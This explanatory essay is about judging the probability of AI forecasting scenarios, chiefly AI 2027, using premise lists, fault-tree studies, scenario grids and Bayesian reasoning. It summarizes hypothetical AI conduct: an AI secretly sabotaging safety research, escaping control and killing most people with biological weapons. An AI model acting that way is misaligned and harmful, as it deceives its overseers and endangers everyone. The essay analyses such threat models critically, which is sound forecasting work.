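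The ending needs a separate estimate. Even if all five premises hold, the jobs might last a few years longer, so the reader gives the outcome a 60 per cent chance within S. The jobs could also go without S, perhaps through a long recession or because cheaper AI takes over small parts of many jobs. The reader gives that a 10 per cent chance in all the futures where S does not happen. The total is:

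0.17 × 0.6 + 0.83 × 0.1 = 0.185, or about 18.5 per cent

The chance that the story happens and ends as written is about 10 per cent, but the chance of the same outcome by any route is nearly twice that. Someone who dismisses the outcome because the story is far-fetched ignores the other routes, which account for almost half of its probability.

The calculation also shows which estimate deserves the most effort. Raising the chance of the outcome within S by 10 points adds only 1.7 points to the total, while raising its chance outside S by 10 points adds 8.3, because most of the probability lies outside S. The story is almost entirely about what happens within S, so the reader has to look elsewhere to estimate the chance outside it.

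These results are rough. If each premise has a probability of 60 per cent instead of 70, the story's probability falls to 8 per cent, and at 80 per cent it rises to 33.

### What *AI 2027* needs

*AI 2027* is a good test because its team has explained how they wrote it. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. Eli Lifland, a team member, described the resulting compromise to Daniel Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. They wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. They tried to choose what they thought most likely on the main points, such as timing, government involvement and whether the AI would have dangerous goals, but filled in many details that they knew were individually improbable.

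In the story, AI agents improve at coding until the end of 2026 and speed up AI research. In early 2027 they are close to fully automating coding, and China steals the leading model from an American company called OpenBrain. AI then improves itself, becoming superintelligent about a year after automating coding and acquiring goals that conflict with people's as it does so. Staff notice signs that it is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending they continue, AI and robots take over the economy, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending they switch to a safer design, which works.

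A reader's list for the race ending might look like this:

| Premise | Does the ending depend on it? |
|---|---|
| AI automates coding in early 2027 | Not on the date. It could happen later |
| Superintelligence follows within about a year | Partly. A slower rise would leave more time to react |
| China steals the leading model and stays close behind | Only on the pressure to race, which could have another cause |
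| AI acquires goals that conflict with people's | Yes |
| Leaders see warning signs and carry on | Yes, or else they miss the signs altogether |
| Nobody else has the means to stop the AI (unstated) | Yes |

The fourth premise shows why breadth matters. The team had to give the AI particular goals, and chose a version in which it comes to value, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any purpose. Lifland recalled giving that version a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. A reader who multiplied by 15 per cent here would badly underestimate the probability of the ending, because many other conflicting goals would also lead to it. The biological weapons are a similar case, because Lifland thought the takeover could succeed in many ways once everyone was relying on AI with conflicting goals.

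The slowdown ending starts from roughly the same premises as the race ending, so anyone who doubts that AI will soon automate research should give both a lower probability. The team wrote the race ending first. They added the slowdown ending partly to work out what success would require, and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look too confident. They tried to write a version in which making AI safe took longer than a pause of two or three months, but could not make the politics seem realistic. The slowdown ending therefore also assumes that the safety problem can be solved in a few months.

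### The date and the missing surprises

The team's mode was 2027, but their medians were later. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gives median dates for a "superhuman coder", which the story reaches in early 2027. After the forecasters allowed for factors outside their models, the medians were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Nikola Jurkovic and 2033 for the forecasting company FutureSearch. Alexander, introducing the scenario on Astral Codex Ten, suggested treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that he saw only about a one in five chance of things moving that fast or faster. The team's later model pushed full automation of coding back by a further three to five years.

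The way the team wrote the story also made it tidy. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a researcher speaking personally called it "unrealistically smooth". The researcher argued that choosing the most plausible next step each time leads to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project takes because each stage seems straightforward. Real events include surprises such as wars, tariffs on chips and sudden regulation. Some surprises speed things up, but the researcher thought the biggest ones would cause delays. The criticism came from someone who agreed that AI would probably destroy humanity within years and who found the slowdown ending even less realistic than the team did.

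Lifland told Filan much the same. If some extraordinary event has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, the most likely story for any given month leaves it out. But over 24 months, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 per cent. A two-year story made only of the most likely months is therefore unlikely as a whole. Lifland thought the team should perhaps have included more such events, but each one would have been improbable on its own and easy for critics to attack.

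Readers can correct for this by widening the range of dates, allowing more time for delays than for lucky breaks. Inserting a particular crisis wouldn't fix the problem, because it would make the story less probable even as it made it more typical of real history.

The MIRI essay also disputed the premise that one company would have a clear lead. In the comments on *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one of the scenario's authors replied that the race had turned out closer than expected, but that a lead of a couple of months within a few years was still a reasonable guess. Even a premise this small can matter, because OpenBrain can slow down without falling behind only if it has some lead.

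### The defenders who stand still

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, found a more important premise that the team had not stated. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he pointed out that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. Yet in the same story, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029.

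Buterin took the biological attack as an example. Better air filtering might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people immediately that they are infected by 3, and strengthening their immune systems by 1.5. Together these make a factor of 18, which he thought enough to stop even measles from spreading. He made similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Software developers with superintelligent tools could find the flaws in their code before releasing it, and people's own AIs could warn them when another AI was manipulating them. Even an imperfect defence might deter the AI from attacking if the attack had a good chance of partly failing.

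His reply also has premises, some of which he lists. The leading AI must not control all the world's police and physical security, be able to disable everyone else's computers at once, or dominate what people read and hear. These conditions are hard to meet in a story where governments have handed most decisions to AI by 2030 and the Chinese AI, the obvious rival, also has goals that conflict with people's. His reply depends most on whether defenders would keep capable AI that the leading system did not control. If they would, the race ending becomes less likely, even if we accept every date in the story.

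### A premise inside a formula

Important premises can also be easy to miss in a model-based forecast. One of the models behind *AI 2027* extrapolated AI's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that AI can complete with a given reliability. About half of the model's simulations assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10 per cent less time than the one before.

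In mid-2025 a computational physicist worked through the code and showed how much depended on that choice. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total time for all later doublings is:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

There are infinitely many doublings, but the time they take adds up to a finite total, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. That date depends only on the first doubling time and the 10 per cent. It would be the same if AI started with a time horizon of a nanosecond, or if a superhuman coder had to complete tasks lasting a trillion years. Yet the original model included no uncertainty in the 10 per cent, although it did in many other inputs.

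Lifland and Kokotajlo dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth, paid the critic $500 and agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. They still thought superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were a serious possibility. Their updated model put the probability at roughly 25 to 40 per cent, and they said it would stay above 10 per cent even for someone confident that growth would not accelerate in this way.

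They also had a reason for expecting acceleration. If AI eventually becomes better than people at tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. This argument is reasonable for the long run, but it doesn't show when the acceleration will matter. Lifland told Filan that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape was one of the method's biggest limitations.

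The critique weakens the evidence for the story's date more than the story itself. The team had chosen 2027 before they finished the model, using Kokotajlo's median at the time, and Lifland said the timing forecasts mainly explained their reasoning. The story and the model are therefore not two independent reasons to expect superhuman coders in 2027. FutureSearch added, in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, that it is hard to account for every factor when forecasting inside any model. Lifland's own median moved from 2028 to 2030 when he allowed for factors the model left out.

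### When multiplying makes everything look unlikely

Splitting a claim into premises can also mislead. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the error the *multiple-stage fallacy*, using the example of a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50 per cent chance, which made his overall chance about 2 per cent. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25 per cent chance of getting through the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74 per cent, and he won the nomination.

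Events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen, so Trump's victory alone doesn't show that the original estimate was wrong. The gap between 25 and 74 per cent is better evidence that it was. A candidate who has passed four difficult stages is probably stronger than expected, and so likely to pass the next.

According to Yudkowsky, people make three mistakes when they multiply the probabilities of a claim's stages. They don't adjust the later stages enough for success in the earlier ones, they forget that there may be other routes to the outcome, and they avoid assigning probabilities near 100 per cent. The last mistake can make almost any claim look unlikely. Ten stages at 80 per cent each give 11 per cent overall, and a ten-stage claim with a 90 per cent chance of being true needs about 99 per cent at each stage.

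In his criticism of *AI 2027*, Marcus supposed that the race ending had eight critical conditions, gave each a 5 per cent chance and treated them as independent "for simplicity". Multiplying the chances gave about 4 in 100 billion, and he concluded that he was much more likely to be hit by an asteroid. If he had given each condition a 70 per cent chance, the answer would have been about 6 per cent, over a billion times higher.

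The assumption of independence is the least believable part. It implies that someone who had watched seven of the conditions come true would still give the eighth only a 5 per cent chance. Lifland, by contrast, expects fast automation of coding to go with a fast rise to superintelligence. If AI automates coding sooner than expected, progress must need less computing power and fewer new ideas than people thought, so the next stage should be easier too.

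Marcus also blurred the difference between a late premise and a false one. He was right that a delay in any condition would push back the whole timeline, but a story that runs five years late can still reach the same ending. He was fairer in complaining that the team did not give a probability for each of the story's unlikely premises. Their supplements have forecasts for some premises, including the timing and the AI's goals, but readers have to connect them themselves.

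Multiplying probabilities can still be useful despite these problems. Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already assumed success at the earlier stages, and that he knew of only one plausible route to revival. He admitted that his first version had included so many "other" problems that they added up to a 75 per cent chance of failure. He also pointed out that businesses routinely use the method to estimate how many potential customers will end up buying, and that it does better than guessing the total. But a business can measure each step on thousands of customers, while the premises of an AI scenario will be tested once, if at all, so readers have less evidence to check their guesses against.

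The opposite trick makes an outcome look almost certain. As *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains, someone can list many routes to a disaster, overestimate the probability of each a little and add the probabilities up. Twelve routes at 8 per cent each come to 96 per cent. If the true figure for each is 2 per cent, the total cannot be more than 24 per cent. Adding also double-counts any future in which two of the routes are open.

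### Telling the two errors apart

It helps to write down a direct estimate of the outcome's probability before listing any premises. If the full story then seems more probable than the outcome alone, the reader is committing the conjunction fallacy and has to lower the estimate for the story or raise the one for the outcome. If the product of the premises' probabilities is far below the direct estimate, the reader may have been swayed by a good story or may have set the premises' probabilities too low.

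A reader can test this by imagining that the first four premises have come true and asking whether the last still deserves only 70 per cent. In the office-jobs example, that means AI can already do a month's work, it is cheap, the courts allow it and employers have reorganised around it. If each of the last three premises now seems 90 per cent likely, the story's probability rises from 17 to 36 per cent and the outcome's from 18.5 to about 28 per cent. If the reader still has the same doubts, the original figure stands.

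As another check, a reader can estimate two neighbouring premises as one. Two premises at 70 per cent each imply 49 per cent for the pair. If the reader would have given the pair 65 per cent when asked directly, splitting the premises has probably made the estimate too low. The reader can then suppose that each premise in turn is false and ask whether the ending could still happen. If it easily could, either the premise is too narrow or the reader has underestimated the chance of reaching the ending another way.

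Sceptics should also split their own forecast into premises. For AI to barely change office work by 2035, perhaps the technology has to stall, nobody can find a way round the obstacle, investors have to lose patience, and employers have to make little use of the AI they already have. Four premises at 65 per cent each give about 18 per cent, hardly more than for the dramatic story. If both figures are right, about 65 per cent of the probability lies in futures that fit neither account, and the reader should be able to describe some of them. If none comes to mind, at least one figure is probably too low, or the reader has not looked hard enough for other futures.

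## Finding the futures that were not written

Readers have to search deliberately for futures that no scenario describes, because people tend to overlook what a list leaves out, even when warned that it is incomplete.

### Why gaps go unnoticed

Engineers use *fault trees*, diagrams that sort a machine's possible failures into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012, reprinted from 1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when some branches are missing. They showed students a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how many of every 100 failures each branch would cause. One group saw six branches plus a seventh category, "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three of the six branches, plus the same final category. The researchers told every group that the main branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

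Students who allowed for the missing branches would have moved those branches' share into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, gave the average estimates, in failures per 100:

| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | First shortened tree (29 people) | Second shortened tree (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | missing |
| Starting system | 19.5 | missing | 35.7 |
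| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | missing |
| Ignition | 14.4 | missing | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | missing |
| Mischief | 5.1 | missing | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The branches missing from the first shortened tree had accounted for 39 failures in the full tree, but "all other problems" rose by only about 6. In the second, the missing branches had accounted for 53, and "all other problems" rose by 15. People assigned most of the missing share to the branches they could still see.

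A second study replicated this result and found that people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. Similarly, someone who has read about only one way AI could end in disaster may overestimate that route's share of the danger and underestimate the total danger.

The researchers also tested professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the first shortened one. The second group gave "all other problems" 21.5, but the first group's answers implied it should have been 44.1. Slovic and colleagues described the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40 per cent of the missing share into the final category, compared with 16 per cent for students who saw the same tree. A later study, *Ease of Recall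 vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

Researchers have disagreed about why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. That trust would be reasonable with a repair manual, but it is much less so with a set of AI scenarios, whose writers had reasons other than completeness for choosing what to write.

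News coverage leaves similar gaps. In a comparison described by Slovic and colleagues, two American newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The public's estimates of how many people died of each cause had a correlation of about 0.70 with the number of deaths the papers reported. Diabetes, emphysema and stomach cancer hardly appeared in either paper and were among the causes people underestimated most. The newspapers may have been following public opinion as well as shaping it. But even people who accurately judge how often something appears in the news can misjudge how common it is, because the coverage is unrepresentative.

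### Asking what else could have happened

A reader can look for missing futures by starting from an existing scenario. They pick out the few events that decide the ending and ask what could have happened instead of each one. They then follow each alternative for a step or two to see if it leads anywhere new.

In *AI 2027*, the deciding event is the committee's vote after the signs of sabotage. The two endings follow from the two possible results, but other things could have happened:

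- The committee can't agree, so the company carries on while its members argue.
- Someone leaks the evidence, and a court or Congress takes the decision away from the committee.
- The company slows down but its Chinese rival doesn't.
- The warning is a false alarm. The company pauses, finds nothing wrong and takes the next warning less seriously.

The first of these probably leads back to the race ending, which slightly raises the probability of a future already on the list. The other three could lead to futures that aren't on it.

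Readers who think only of choices the characters could make can find other ideas in a list, compiled by Slovic and colleagues, of things experts overlook when they assess risks. One is that a single accident can disable several safeguards at once. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. In an AI scenario, several companies might rely on monitoring software with the same flaw. Another is that people change their behavior in response to safety measures. Dams and levees make floods rarer but encourage building on the flood plain, so the average yearly damage can go up. Similarly, a convincing safety technique could lead governments to hand over decisions they would otherwise have kept. The list also includes human error and slow, cumulative harm, which are hard to make exciting in a story.

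This method mostly finds futures close to the original story. Every alternative to the committee's vote starts from a world where AI has already automated coding, so none of them can show what happens if it hasn't.

### Crossing the drivers

*Morphological analysis* covers more possible futures because it starts from *drivers* rather than a story. Drivers are the uncertain factors that do most to distinguish one future from another. The analyst chooses a few and lists the values each could take. Each combination of one value per driver is a cell in a grid of possible futures. The analyst removes the contradictory combinations, places the known scenarios in the grid and looks at the cells that are still empty.

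*Polyscene* gives a simple example, loosely based on Shell's 1972 planning exercise. Its two drivers are whether the oil-producing countries' cartel holds together and whether the Middle East is at war. These give four outcomes, of which the planners examined two. The two they left out included the one Shell expected, a united cartel in a peaceful region. The example also illustrates a real contradiction, because a cartel that has split up cannot keep enforcing an embargo.

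A small grid for AI could have four drivers:

- *Pace.* Progress is fast if AI automates AI research by 2035, and gradual if AI keeps improving but hasn't done so by then. It stalls if AI stops improving while it still depends on people to keep it running.
- *Concentration.* The leading systems belong to a few developers if others need more than a year to match them, and to many if others catch up within months.
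- *Slowdown.* Governments or developers deliberately hold back the best systems for at least two months, or they don't.
- *Control.* Control succeeds if AI does what its operators want or they can stop it. It fails if AI pursues other aims and nobody can stop it.

Pace here means how fast AI would advance if nobody held it back. Without that condition, *AI 2040* would count as gradual because governments delay superintelligence for ten years, and the first driver would overlap with the third.

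There are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. If AI still depends on people to keep it running, people can stop it, so a stall contradicts a failure of control. That removes four cells and leaves 20. The scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) help to fill the grid:

| Pace and concentration | No slowdown, control succeeds | No slowdown, control fails | Slowdown, control succeeds | Slowdown, control fails |
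|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, few | *Europe 2031* | *AI 2027*, race ending | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending; *AI 2040* | Empty |
| Fast, many | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Gradual, few | *Big AI* (CFG) | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Gradual, many | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Stalls, few | Empty | Contradictory | Empty | Contradictory |
| Stalls, many | *The Plateau* (CFG) | Contradictory | Empty | Contradictory |

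Some of these placements are debatable. *AI 2040* is in the top row because two governments could hardly delay superintelligence for a decade if many other developers could build it. *Europe 2031* is mainly about who owns AI, and the dependence it describes seems to require AI that does what its owners want. *The Plateau* is in the bottom row because other developers can catch up once the leaders stop improving. In one of its endings, *Decentralised Mayhem*, AI-driven cyberattacks do great damage, so a future can be bad even if control succeeds.

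These scenarios fill only five of the 20 cells, and three of those are in the top row. One empty cell in that row has fast progress, a few leading developers and a slowdown, but control still fails. Perhaps the pause ends too early, or the new design only looks safe. Such a failure seems at least as plausible as the quick technical success in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending. People who campaign for a slowdown may not want to write about one that fails.

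In the second row, the first empty cell is the neglected future in which cheap copies soon match the best American models. The next empty cell is close to Buterin's objection to *AI 2027*, because if many people have capable AI, one system could escape control without taking over. The value "control fails" is therefore too broad, and a more careful grid would distinguish losing control of one system from losing control of most.

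The first empty cell in the fourth row is for scenarios with gradual progress, many developers, no slowdown and successful control. In such a future, AI spreads through hospitals and tax offices over twenty years, which many people would call the most ordinary outcome.

Although 15 of the 20 cells are empty, these scenarios don't necessarily miss three-quarters of the probability, because the cells aren't equally likely. Some may be empty because those futures are implausible. In a stall, for example, it is hard to see how a few developers could stay more than a year ahead of everyone else unless something like a shortage of chips held the others back.

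The reader can test an empty cell by writing five or six plain sentences that lead from today to that future. If a step requires people to act against their obvious interests for no reason, or requires something physically unrealistic, the reader can give the cell a very low probability. But the reader should be able to name the obstacle, because finding a future hard to picture isn't enough to rule it unlikely.

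### How the European scenarios took shape

CFG used the same method on a larger scale. It began with 25 factors that could affect important policy decisions and cut them to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. The nine included whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether one developer is at least a year ahead of the rest, and whether at least 20 countries or regions sign a binding safety agreement. CFG treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

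Instead of judging all 512, the team looked for pairs and triplets of answers that it could rule out. This is efficient, because rejecting one pair of answers removes a quarter of the combinations. But a mistake at this stage also removes a great many futures, and not all of CFG's reasons were about contradictions:

- It ruled out an escalating arms race between America and China without automated AI research, arguing that governments would not otherwise make AI a security priority.
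- It left out powerful models that anyone can download but that nobody misuses on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more for policy.
- Where there was no global agreement, it ruled out having one developer a year ahead of everyone else while America's lead over China was less than a year.

The first rule is doubtful. Governments can race towards something that doesn't work yet, as the United States did when it began building an atomic bomb because it feared Germany would get one first. The second is reasonable for a policy exercise, but anyone who estimates probabilities from the finished set will miss a harmless future that the set's authors didn't consider unlikely. The third overlooks the possibility that the developer a year ahead is Chinese. America's lead would then be less than a year, so both statements would be true.

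The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, then sought feedback from 20 experts outside the AI industry. In the original arms-race story, competition led to open conflict. Some reviewers thought a long stand-off was also possible, so CFG wrote both endings. Other people can often find a missing branch more easily than the authors, and readers can get the same benefit by showing a grid to someone who disagrees with them.

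A reader who wants to know what could interrupt a smooth story will also find several good candidates among the factors that CFG cut. These include a global recession, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that disrupts the supply of chips, and a public that wants AI development shut down. CFG classed them as causes of its nine main factors rather than as main factors, which is sensible when designing a grid.

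CFG considered giving its scenarios probabilities and decided against it. It wanted policymakers to take each one seriously, whichever was more likely.

### A computer search and what it missed

*Polyscene*, which appeared in October 2026, automates the search. An analyst describes the starting position, what each actor wants, and which events can happen under which conditions. The program then finds every outcome it can reach within a set maximum number of events and writes one story for each. It ignores how likely the outcomes are, so it doesn't favor familiar futures over strange ones.

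One test covered China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, starting from their relations on 1 January 2021. Each of the 15 pairs of countries could end at war or at peace, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible outcomes. Limited to five events, the program reached eight of these outcomes, and across the eight, five different pairs were at war. By 1 January 2026, three of those five pairs had fought: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the other ten pairs had gone to war.

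The result is less impressive than it first seems. Someone who picked five of the 15 pairs at random would have only about a 2 per cent chance of including all three wars. But all three wars were between pairs that were hostile or tense at the start, and there were only seven such pairs. Picking five of those seven at random would include all three wars about 29 per cent of the time. The researchers also built the model after the wars had happened and counted even a two-day exchange of strikes as a war. They present the exercise as an illustration rather than a test.

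The program's failures are more instructive. Another test concerned a European manufacturer whose parts came from Asia through the Suez Canal. The program found three outcomes: the canal closed, shipping diverted, or both. Shipping companies did divert from December 2023, but because of attacks in the Red Sea rather than the blocked canal in the program's story. In January 2024 Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted production at European plants because parts and materials were late. None of the program's stories included a halt in production.

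The reason was the program's budget of five events. In the model, a factory stops only after six: a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from its spare stock. Written scenarios have a similar limit, set by their length and their readers' patience. Futures that depend on many small steps, such as a slow loss of skills or a gradual transfer of decisions to AI, are the most likely to exceed it. Readers can look for these futures by asking what would happen if the story went on for another ten years.

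The program also had a gap that a larger budget wouldn't have fixed. When drought reduced traffic through the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some of its cargo across Panama by rail. The program could not find this response because the model had no railway. A reader's grid has the same weakness, since a future that depends on an unlisted driver has no cell.

The program is also designed to leave out the uneventful future. Planners want scenarios that challenge their expectations, so it rejects any story that ends with the expected outcome. In these tests, the expected outcome was peace between all six countries and normal traffic on every route. None of the three outcomes the program found for the Strait of Hormuz had happened by 1 January 2026, and the outcome it had excluded happened instead.

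### When a longer list makes everything seem likely

Searching for more futures can also make estimates worse. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock asked political experts to explore many possible futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. According to *Mind Wide Open*, a post about the book on the blog Bet On It, the experts' probabilities totalled about 100 per cent beforehand and an average of 158 per cent after the Canadian exercise. The experts had raised their estimates for events that never happened, which made their forecasts less accurate.

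The effect was strongest among flexible, open-minded specialists, whom Tetlock called "foxes". Foxes usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, but here the hedgehogs' habit of dismissing strange possibilities protected them. Advice to look for missing futures may therefore do the most harm to the people most willing to follow it.

The car experiment and the Canadian exercise seem to show opposite errors. People gave too little probability to causes that weren't on the list, and too much to futures they had just explored. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered an explanation that covers both. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of *support*, or how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

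support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Describing an event in more detail, or *unpacking* it, usually increases its support. "The car won't start because of the starting system, the ignition, mischief or something else" has more support than "the car won't start because of something else", even when both cover the same causes.

If each point in the students' answers for the full tree counts as one unit of support, the battery, fuel and engine have 53.3 units and everything else has 46.8. In the first shortened tree, "all other problems" received 14 per cent. If the battery, fuel and engine still have 53.3 units, that 14 per cent is only about 8.7 units, because 8.7 ÷ (53.3 + 8.7) = 0.14. Putting the remaining causes under one vague label removed more than four-fifths of their support.

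The same formula can produce a total above 100 per cent. Suppose there are four equally likely futures, and each has 3 units of support when someone describes it. The other three would have 9 units between them if described separately, but lumped together as "anything else" they have only 6. A reader who judges one future at a time will give each 3 ÷ (3 + 6), or 33 per cent, so the four add up to 133 per cent. If the reader describes all four and compares them, each gets 3 ÷ 12, or 25 per cent.

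The theory also predicts that the probabilities people give to a future and its opposite will still add up to 100 per cent. A reader who considers only one scenario, and gives it 33 per cent and everything else 67, will therefore see nothing wrong. According to Tversky and Koehler, the problem gets worse when the evidence fits several possibilities. News that AI is improving quickly fits a race, a treaty and a failed slowdown equally well, so it can make all three seem more likely even though at most one can happen.

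The psychologist Wisniewski and colleagues found that unpacking a category into examples did not generally make people judge it more likely, and that untypical examples made them judge it less likely. Illustrating "everything else" with bizarre futures may therefore make it seem less probable than giving no examples would, so ordinary examples are safer.

This theory also makes the car experiment harder to interpret. The study took its "correct" figures from the students who saw the full tree, not from repair records. Those students may have overestimated the smaller branches because they saw them listed. The experiment shows that the groups' answers were inconsistent, but not which group was closer to the truth.

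### Making the list add up to 100 per cent

The remedy is to put the futures on one list, without overlap, and give them probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. The list needs a *residual category*, a single share of probability covering all the futures it doesn't name. It is best to set this share first, because if it is set last it tends to get whatever is left over.

For example, suppose a reader has judged the five occupied cells of the AI grid one at a time. The numbers are invented:

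| Future | First estimate | After reserving 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, few developers, no slowdown, control succeeds | 30% | 15% |
| Fast, few developers, no slowdown, control fails | 25% | 12.5% |
| Fast, few developers, slowdown, control succeeds | 25% | 12.5% |
| Gradual, few developers, no slowdown, control succeeds | 35% | 17.5% |
| Stall, many developers, no slowdown, control succeeds | 25% | 12.5% |
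| Every other future | 0% | 30% |
| Total | 140% | 100% |

Because the reader reserves 30 per cent, the five futures must share the other 70, half of their original total. Halving every estimate is only a starting point, because it assumes that the reader overestimated each future by the same proportion. The estimates for the futures they have read about in most detail are probably the most inflated and should usually be cut by more than half. If the reader wrote down estimates before exploring the scenarios, and those estimates added up to 100 per cent, they may be a better starting point.

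The reader can then check the 30 per cent by naming a few of the futures inside it. They might give the slow spread of AI through ordinary institutions 15 per cent, cheap copies that match the best models 10, and a slowdown that fails 10. Those three come to 35 per cent, with many others uncounted. The 30 per cent may be too low, or naming the three may have made them seem likelier than they are. Both are probably true to some extent, so raising the figure to 35 or 40 per cent makes more sense than adding up a figure for every empty cell. Asking for numbers out of 100 instead of probabilities may help a little, since Tversky and Koehler found the effect weaker for frequencies, but it won't solve the problem, because the students in the car experiment were already answering in that form.

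When a future becomes important enough to have its own line, its probability should come out of the residual category. That category should never reach zero, because the grid can't include drivers that nobody has thought of. It can also be too large. Someone who puts 80 per cent in "something else" will rarely be surprised, but has very little to plan with.

The residual category can include severe futures as well as mild ones. In the AI grid, it includes a slowdown that fails, a gradual loss of control, and twenty uneventful years of better office software. To estimate the total risk of losing control, the reader has to decide what share of the residual category would end that way. If that share is a fifth, a residual category with a 30 per cent probability adds 6 percentage points to the 12.5 per cent already on the list.

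## How much a selected set of scenarios can tell a reader

A reader can't work out how probable each possible future is by counting the scenarios that describe it. The count depends on what people like to write as well as on what is likely to happen, and nobody can separate the two from the count alone. If most of the scenarios a reader has read end in catastrophe, that could be because catastrophe is likely, because people like to write about it, or both.

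### Stories that would have appeared anyway

*Bayes' rule* gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is on course to take over. If it is, somebody will almost certainly publish a takeover story, say with a probability of 0.95. But takeover is frightening and easy to dramatise, so somebody would probably publish such a story even if AI were on course for nothing of the kind, say with a probability of 0.90. Once the story appears, the reader's belief should be:

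(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.095 ÷ 0.905, or about 10.5 per cent

The story's existence has raised the belief by half a percentage point. If people wrote takeover stories only when they had good grounds, and the probability of a false alarm were therefore 0.10 instead of 0.90, the same story would raise the belief to 51 per cent.

With the original figures, a reader would learn more from finding no takeover stories than from finding one. The probability of finding none would be 0.05 if takeover were coming and 0.10 if it were not, so the reader's belief in takeover would fall from 10 per cent to about 5. The reader wouldn't learn much from finding a story, because they would almost certainly find one either way.

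What a reader can conclude from evidence depends on how it was selected. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to land heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If they had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever happened, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, bringing them to 8 to 1. If they report every head and never mention tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

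Many scenarios open with a list of AI's recent successes. The list may be accurate, but a reader can't tell how much evidence it gives for rapid progress without knowing whether the author would have mentioned failures too.

### What people do with one-sided evidence

People often fail to allow for missing evidence even when they know it is missing. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (1996), Brenner, Koehler and Tversky gave students short accounts of six legal cases. In one, a union official sued a chain of drugstores after a manager had him arrested for talking to staff on the shop floor. Everyone read a neutral summary. Some then read only the plaintiff's arguments, some only the defendant's, and some both. They then predicted how many of 20 people who had read both sides would favour the plaintiff.

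The researchers made this as easy as they could by including no new facts in the arguments and repeatedly reminding students in the instructions that the 20 people had seen both sides. Even so, students who had read only the plaintiff's side predicted 12.3 votes on average, and those who had read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. When 203 other students watched actors deliver longer versions of the arguments in two of the cases, the predictions were further apart, at 12.6 and 7.7.

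The students who heard one side were also more confident. Brenner and colleagues asked for a range with a 90 per cent chance of containing the true number of votes. In the video experiment, the average range was 7.9 votes wide for people who had heard one side and 8.6 for people who had heard both, although the one-sided predictions were no more accurate. The researchers argue that confidence depends mainly on how consistent the available information is. A good scenario is very consistent, because its author has removed whatever didn't fit.

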